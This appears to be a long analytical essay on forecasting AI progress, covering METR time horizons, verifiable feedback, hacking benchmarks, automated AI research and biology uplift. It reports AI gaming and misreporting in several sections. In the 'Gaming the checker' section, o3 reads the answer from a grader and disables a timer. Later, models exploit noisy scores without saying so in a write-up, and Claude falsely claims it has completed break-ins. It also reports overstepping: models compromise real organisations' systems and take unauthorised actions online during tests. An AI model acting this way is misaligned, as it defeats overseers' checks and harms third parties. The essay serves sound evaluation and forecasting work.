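Steinhardt's three conditions shouldn't get all the credit for his success. His main method was to measure how fast models were improving at each kind of task and extend the trend, and GPT-4 was already good at programming. Still, he chose mathematics when the forecasters he quoted expected slower progress there. He also expected robots to lag, because physical data are expensive and evolution has made people good at handling objects. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a model Ferrari by 2030. (The next section deals with his forecast for hacking.)

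### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. (In reinforcement learning, "horizon" means the number of decisions, which is usually higher for longer tasks.) In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's driving software.

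METR started with published AI scores on each benchmark and estimates of how long the tasks take people. It assumed that a model's odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. Where only an overall score was available, it used a factor of about 1.8, the average in its own software tests. With that factor, a model that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be one hour. METR then calculated the time horizon that would produce each model's actual score. For driving, it instead used the average time between failures.

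| Domain | Type of check | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | tests or answer keys | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | scripts that inspect the result | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving software | time between failures | measured differently | about 20 months |

Verifiability doesn't explain the short time horizon in computer use. In OSWorld, the main benchmark, an agent looks at a screen and operates ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. After each attempt, a script inspects the computer, for instance checking whether a spreadsheet contains the right values. This check is nearly as good as software tests.

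The models probably struggled with seeing and clicking. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. This can't be the only reason for their poor results, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. They likely also had a weaker prior for these tasks, since the internet contains a huge amount of finished code but few detailed records of people moving through menus.

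However, the verifier's law is about how easily models improve, not where they start, and computer use was improving about as fast as software. METR's data on computer use end in March 2025. That September, Anthropic reported a score of 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of OSWorld, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4. Students who didn't know the programs had scored 72.4% on the original version, and the median task took them about two minutes, so these results don't establish that AI exceeds expert users or can handle longer tasks. But the results fit the idea that a domain with good checks can catch up quickly from a poor start.

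Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives another reason the gap may have been smaller than it looked. Fithian reanalysed METR's software results and found that thirty-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steeply for longer tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If computer use follows a similar curve, models needed less improvement to catch up than a ratio of 40 or 100 suggests.

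Tesla's slow improvement also fits the law, because a car's serious failures are rare and hard to learn from. But it is weak evidence, since it concerns one company's product and METR had to use a different method.

How long a task takes is not always a good guide to its difficulty. Models' success at answering questions about videos barely depended on the video's length, even when METR counted only the relevant parts. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. If so, difficulty depends more on the number of steps than on the time a task takes, which fits the reinforcement learning theory.

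Time horizons on software tasks have grown rapidly since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Among models released since 2024, the time horizon doubled every 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra were finishing tasks that take people about a working week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

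The doubling times are more trustworthy than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added longer tasks.

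### Selection and investment

Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. His evidence therefore includes few tasks that are hard to verify, and we can't tell from it whether AI does worse at those. METR's comparison has the same weakness, because nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, and they hardly cover the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

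Researchers have since tested models on work that needs human judgement, and the models do worse at it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included such tasks in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But the models are improving even at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

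An earlier METR study, from August 2025, scored the same work in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but people who read the code found none that the projects could have used without changes. Common faults were too few new tests, poor formatting and generally low quality. The verifier's law would predict this result, since training against automatic tests improves only the qualities that the tests measure.

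The gap between benchmarks and daily work can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found for their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Checking doesn't explain the whole difference, because daily work also depends on project knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require. No model solved more than 30% of the messier half of METR's original tasks, the half that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes as more realistic.

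Another objection is that laboratories invest more where checking is easy, so money may explain the faster progress. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatic checks added so much ability per dollar that it used computing power originally meant for pretraining. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, writes that companies with new computing clusters love to increase the computation and watch the scores rise. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, suspects that developers aimed much of their new training data at software benchmarks, and he doubts that the results apply to other kinds of thinking.

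Investment can improve performance even when a task becomes no easier to check, as it did in chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, apparently because OpenAI had added a large collection of chess games to GPT-4's training data.

For forecasting, it may not matter much whether fast, reliable checking helps directly or by attracting money, as long as it keeps attracting money. The difference would matter if the extra investment gave only a temporary boost. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

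The extra investment did not produce a sudden leap either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen good arguments for very fast progress on easily verified programming tasks, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

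### Gaming the checker

A model that practises against a flawed checker may learn to exploit the flaws instead of doing the task. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks, probably because it could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one run, it was supposed to write a faster program. Instead it found the correct answer in the grader's memory and disabled the part of the timer that would have measured its speed.

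Flaws like these matter more as tasks get harder. A model might fool a checker in 1% of attempts, just as the story judge wrongly praised 1% of ordinary stories. If honest solutions are much rarer than that, most rewarded attempts will be cheats, and training will mostly teach the model to cheat. If the model solved the problem honestly half the time, cheats would make up only one in 51 rewarded attempts. Random errors do less damage because they average out over many verdicts, while a model can exploit the same flaw repeatedly.

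For hard problems, low noise may therefore be the most important of Wei's five properties. Lean has very little noise of this kind, which makes mathematics unusually favourable. Most other checkers need human supervision. When METR evaluates a model, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR also changed or removed some tasks because models could easily cheat on them.

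### Transfer to tasks without a checker

If skills learned on verifiable tasks carried over completely to other work, a forecaster could ignore which tasks have checkers. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two cases. In the first, the problem we want to solve has its own check, such as a set of tests, and a system like AlphaEvolve can keep trying until a solution passes. In the second, only the training problems have known answers, so the model has to learn methods that also work on new problems. It can then create its own checks as it works, for example by writing tests from a plain-language description or checking parts of the problem separately.

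Experiments have had mixed results on whether training a model in one area improves it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little in other areas. The team then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved performance in other areas, but training on written solutions often made it worse. The benefit of training on verifiable problems therefore depends on the training method.

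Developers can also have a model act as the checker. A rubric, which divides quality into many small criteria, can make its judgement more reliable. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for marking answers in 5,000 medical conversations. The criteria include whether an answer advises someone with alarming symptoms to get emergency care. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such criteria in training. A model trained with their best method scored up to 28% higher on part of HealthBench than one trained with a single overall mark from a model checker.

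DeepSeek used models to grade proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), it trained one model to find errors in proofs and used another to confirm that the errors were real. It then used the first model's grades to reward a proof-writing model, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

Judges of this kind can be easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that widely used models often accepted answers that contained no solution, sometimes just a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

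Results from professional work are more encouraging. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other experts compared the professionals' work with the models' without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December. No program can fully check a legal brief, so some of the models' skill must have come from pretraining, human or model-based grading, or transfer from tasks that programs can check. But the tasks came with clear instructions, so they didn't test working out what a client needs, which is often a large part of the job.

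Grading work may be harder for models than producing it, at least in some fields. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Until models can judge such arguments well, developers who want to train them to argue better will have to rely mainly on human graders, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

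## Did hacking and AI research arrive when these predictors said they would?

A hacker can type any command, and an AI researcher can propose any experiment. If the number of choices determined the order in which AI masters tasks, AI should have become good at hacking and AI research long after it mastered driving and yes-or-no forecasting.

Feedback gives a more detailed prediction because some parts of hacking provide more of it than others. An attempt to break into a computer system usually succeeds or fails within seconds, and developers can copy a practice network as often as they like. Models can also learn from a huge amount of public code, hundreds of thousands of published security flaws, and written solutions to hacking competitions. But an intruder may not find out for weeks whether anybody noticed, and spies don't publish records of how they chose their targets.

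AI research divides in a similar way. Much of the work is engineering, such as writing a training program or making it faster, and a test or a score can check the result. It is much harder to check whether a question deserves months of work, or whether the results answer it. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper has a right verdict and the committees err independently, each committee is wrong about 15% of the time. Errors at that rate would only double the number of verdicts a model needs to learn from. The delay is probably a bigger problem, because a conference takes about four months to decide.

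The table gives rough judgements about the parts of each capability. It has no column for the number of choices because that number is practically unlimited in all four rows.

| Part | Feedback | Data to learn from | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into practice networks | fast and reliable | plentiful | strong, but slow at reading code |
| Stealth, choice of targets, long campaigns | late or missing | mostly secret | strong, but rarely measured |
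| Research engineering | fast, mostly reliable | plentiful | strong |
| Choosing questions and judging results | slow, noisy and expensive | many papers, few records of failed ideas | strong, but they often disagree |

If feedback matters most, AI should have become good at the first and third rows before the second and fourth.

### Measured progress in hacking

In August 2024 Zhang and colleagues published *Cybench*, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The best model solved 17.5% of them, and no model working without hints solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the puzzles it was tested on, in every trial.

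The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, found a similar rise. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

The AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for hacking, but at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, revised from the institute's November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the faster rate, the time horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours, reaching that length in August 2027. But by May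 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Six tasks are a small sample, and few experts had worked through them, but the test was clearly too easy to measure the models' limits.

The amount of computing allowed matters too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a separate study, estimates that GPT-5.3 Codex has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the evaluators repeated the failed tasks with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the increase equals about ten months of progress. One would expect such a gain in a domain with fast feedback, where a model can detect that an attempt has failed and try something else.

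Breaking into a whole company takes a much longer series of decisions. The AI Security Institute tests this with simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A newer version soon completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The institute then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

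Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that public users face, and no security team was watching the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the result was still serious enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

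Safeguards on public models give only limited protection, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

### Professionals and real software

Success on a practice network doesn't establish that a model is better than professionals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) compared AI agents with ten paid professionals at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten. One version of it cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. But ARTEMIS reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the professionals did, and it struggled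 with programs that have graphical interfaces.

Finding flaws in real software provides even better evidence, because nobody designed the task to suit AI. In the August 2025 final of a DARPA contest, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks, 14 of them serious. Later that year an OpenAI system found nearly one thousand flaws in the Linux kernel.

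People remain slow at this work because they can't read millions of lines of code closely. A model can, and it can confirm a suspected flaw by making the program crash. Without that confirmation, AI can create more work for experts, who may need hours to refute a plausible report that took minutes to produce. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the widely used program curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because too many were false, and AI had written many of them.

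Steinhardt's 2023 forecast that a leading model would be superhuman at hacking by 2030 already looks correct for finding flaws in code and for breaking into undefended practice networks. There is still no comparison of AI models with the best professionals on a defended network.

### Break-ins during tests

Models have also got into real organisations' systems while developers were testing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

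In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. The test instructions had described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in these tests.

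The incidents are strong evidence that the models can hack real systems as well as artificial test networks. They don't provide a success rate against real targets, because the tests were not designed to measure one, and the organisations the models happened to reach may have been easy to enter.

### Stealth, targets and long campaigns

On an undefended network, an attacker can retry each step of an attack until it works. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and each try at a step has a 75% chance of working. With no defenders, the attacker will eventually complete all 32 steps. If a single failed try gets the attacker caught, the chance of completing them is 0.75^32, or about one in 10,000. If defenders notice one failed try in ten, the chance is about 35%. The steps and the attacker's skill are the same in all three cases, so results from undefended ranges are weak evidence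 of how an attacker would do on defended networks.

Stealth is also harder to learn. The security company Mandiant found that organisations with intruders in their networks in 2024 took a median of 11 days to notice. An attacker caught on the eleventh day can't easily tell which of thousands of actions gave the intrusion away. An evaluator could shorten the delay by adding simulated defenders who raise the alarm at once, but a model trained against them wouldn't necessarily learn to evade real ones.

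A real campaign offers some evidence that these parts lagged in 2025. That September, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. An Anthropic employee explains in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* that the model sometimes claimed to have entered a system when it hadn't, so the hackers had to check its claims. A scoring program on a practice network would have exposed these false claims immediately.

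The models of late 2026 are much better, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of how well they hide or choose targets. The AI Security Institute is adding active defences to its tests. We know that these parts of hacking have weaker feedback, but until the institute reports results, we won't know how far the models' skill at them lags.

### Research that a score can check

AI research allows a clearer comparison because experimenters have tested both parts. Agents do well when they have a fixed score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents outperformed the human baseline, including one on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

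Another is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Each result comes back soon, and a shorter time is clearly better. Agents have exceeded the human baseline, but Prime Intellect, the company that ran the experiment, found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones.

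Engineering isn't completely checkable either. In March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

### Research that needs judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested the other part of research by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

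The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the original authors, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also spent less than half of their model budgets, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard.

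During the project, the agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of running better experiments. So quick criticism is not enough if training hasn't taught an agent how to use it or when to abandon an idea.

Two papers can't represent a whole field. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a second experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

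In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training a language model after pretraining. It measured their results against SDPO, a method published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours on graphics processors, which cost thousands of dollars.

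GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and some of the gain came only from repeating runs, which Epoch AI excluded. With both corrections, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Although a numerical score might help AI do well at this task, each score required a training run, which limited the number of attempts. If a run takes 50 processor-hours, a budget of 3,000 hours allows 60 attempts, while a program learning Go can play millions of games. The scores were also noisy, and both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points above the average by luck alone. The models' reasoning included the fact that this would inflate their results,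 but Sol's write-up didn't.

A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were apparently trained on the SDPO paper, but they still didn't match its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. Even with the main idea available, the models evidently still had difficulty carrying out a complicated experiment, noticing why it failed and deciding what to try next.

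Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) describes a third test, made up of 25 machine-learning problems for which agents had 12 hours and powerful processors. Here too, the agents had to devise their own experiments, as well as their own measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Evidence of faster research

AI seems to be speeding up at least one laboratory a great deal, which is surprising if agents are so weak at research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably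 responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess this conclusion.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace:

1. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must more than double their pace to double the total. They need to improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power used to contribute a third of the progress, and three times as fast if it contributed half. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
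2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is tenfold.

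A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with AI that helps only with engineering. If engineering takes 80% of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher becomes only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. For a tenfold gain, the remaining human work can take no more than a tenth of the original time. Either AI also helps with judgement, or judgement took up little of the working day, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

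Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) concluded in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the programming experiment, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

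The measure of progress may also favour the parts of research that are easier to check. METR's published estimate uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated since 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A laboratory could therefore double its progress on the index while improving more slowly at choosing research questions.

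OpenAI's evidence has a similar limitation. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. The number of tokens each OpenAI researcher generated with AI also more than doubled, but that measures activity rather than discovery. According to the same article, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of research, though these could include most of the important ones.

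Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) gives a more cautious account. It concludes that AI had not significantly sped up AI research as a whole, although it was automating some parts. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate. But weeks later, the laboratory's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

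The laboratories may differ in how good their internal models are and how much they use them. The acceleration is also consistent with the failed experiments, because in those an agent had to run a whole project alone. At a laboratory, an experienced researcher can give the agent the right question, stop it when it goes wrong and ignore its bad ideas. Alpöge played a similar part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

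### The best predictor within each capability

Feedback quality best fits the order of progress within AI research. Agents exceeded human results where they got scores quickly, did poorly where each score took many hours of computing, and clearly failed where the only feedback was experts' judgment at the end. The number of choices can't explain this, because agents can write any program in all three cases. The human baseline doesn't explain it well either, since capable researchers set the standard each time.

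Feedback also explains why hacking came early, but the prior explains part of it too. Anthropic said it hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. The most important feedback may therefore have come from ordinary software tests, which taught skills that carried over to hacking. A forecaster who predicted early success only because hacking itself has a good checker would have been right partly by luck.

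Hacking also came before independent AI research, even within the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol at the company's "High" level in cybersecurity but below that level in AI self-improvement. That order fits the feedback account, though the "High" thresholds in the two areas may not be equally demanding.

Testing models on practice networks with defenders who react could help separate the effect of weak feedback from the effect of skill transfer. If models keep failing there at steps they complete easily when nobody is watching, skill learned from quick, checkable tasks doesn't carry over well to stealth. If they soon succeed without special practice, weak feedback will have slowed AI progress less than the record of AI research suggests.

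## Why did biology and persuasion raise concern early despite slow feedback?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Judging by the quality of feedback, this concern should have come later. Unlike a hacking attempt, an experiment with living cells can take weeks and fail for reasons nobody can identify. By 2026 AI models were also changing people's minds in written conversation more effectively than champion debaters, even though persuasion should have come later than biology. A persuader can say anything, rarely finds out whether a listener's vote changed, and has no program that can test whether an argument will convince people.

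### Answering experts' questions

Biological ability can mean answering questions that experts find hard, helping a novice with laboratory work, or doing that work from start to finish. AI first exceeded experts at answering questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period the top score on the text-only part of a virology test more than quadrupled, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. The AI Security Institute also found that models outperform people with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures. By late 2026, all 13 models in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61% on a test of laboratory methods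 for human pathogens, on which experts had scored 31%.

The models' lead over experts is real but smaller than it looks from the scores, because questions of this type list several statements and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the right ones. If there are five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each one correctly 79% of the time gets the whole answer right 31% of the time, which is the expert score. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 61% judges each statement correctly about 91% of the time.

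Slow feedback didn't hold the models back because, as with AlphaFold, biologists had already done the experiments and recorded the results. Models train on huge numbers of papers and manuals, of which any virologist can read only a small part.

Novices can get some of this knowledge from models, at least for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models got about 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. On one test with long written answers, the two groups did about equally well.

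### Helping a novice in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of uplift, the improvement in a person's success from having AI help. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model a demanding procedure in virology. A random half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to use.

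Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models seemed to help more with parts of the work. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

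The null result on the core tasks is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. If they had doubled the share of people who finished, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference more than half the time. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the mid-2025 models probably didn't give novices a very large advantage, but they may well have given them a modest one.

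One explanation is that text can't convey much of the skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because they needed to see someone do the work. Published papers also make the work look tidier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model trained mostly on papers is good at predicting how an experiment should go, but worse at identifying what went wrong in a particular one.

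Missing hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine a step that needs no manual skill, working out which materials to combine and how. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implies.

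The models had often given wrong advice, and they handled poorly written questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) had argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users. The trial doesn't directly refute them, because someone with more training, time or determination than these students might benefit more from the same advice. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

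### Doing the work from start to finish

In late 2026, AI still depends on people for much laboratory work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and other instruments, but people designed the experiments and operated the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

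Models also have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to commit to the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an equally sensible alternative may have lost points. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Agents had the same difficulty in AI research, where feedback on such choices is also slow.

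### The order of the thresholds

Anthropic raised concern about biology a month before the laboratory trial began, under a policy that sets capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on such risks. The table gives the main announcements from three of them.

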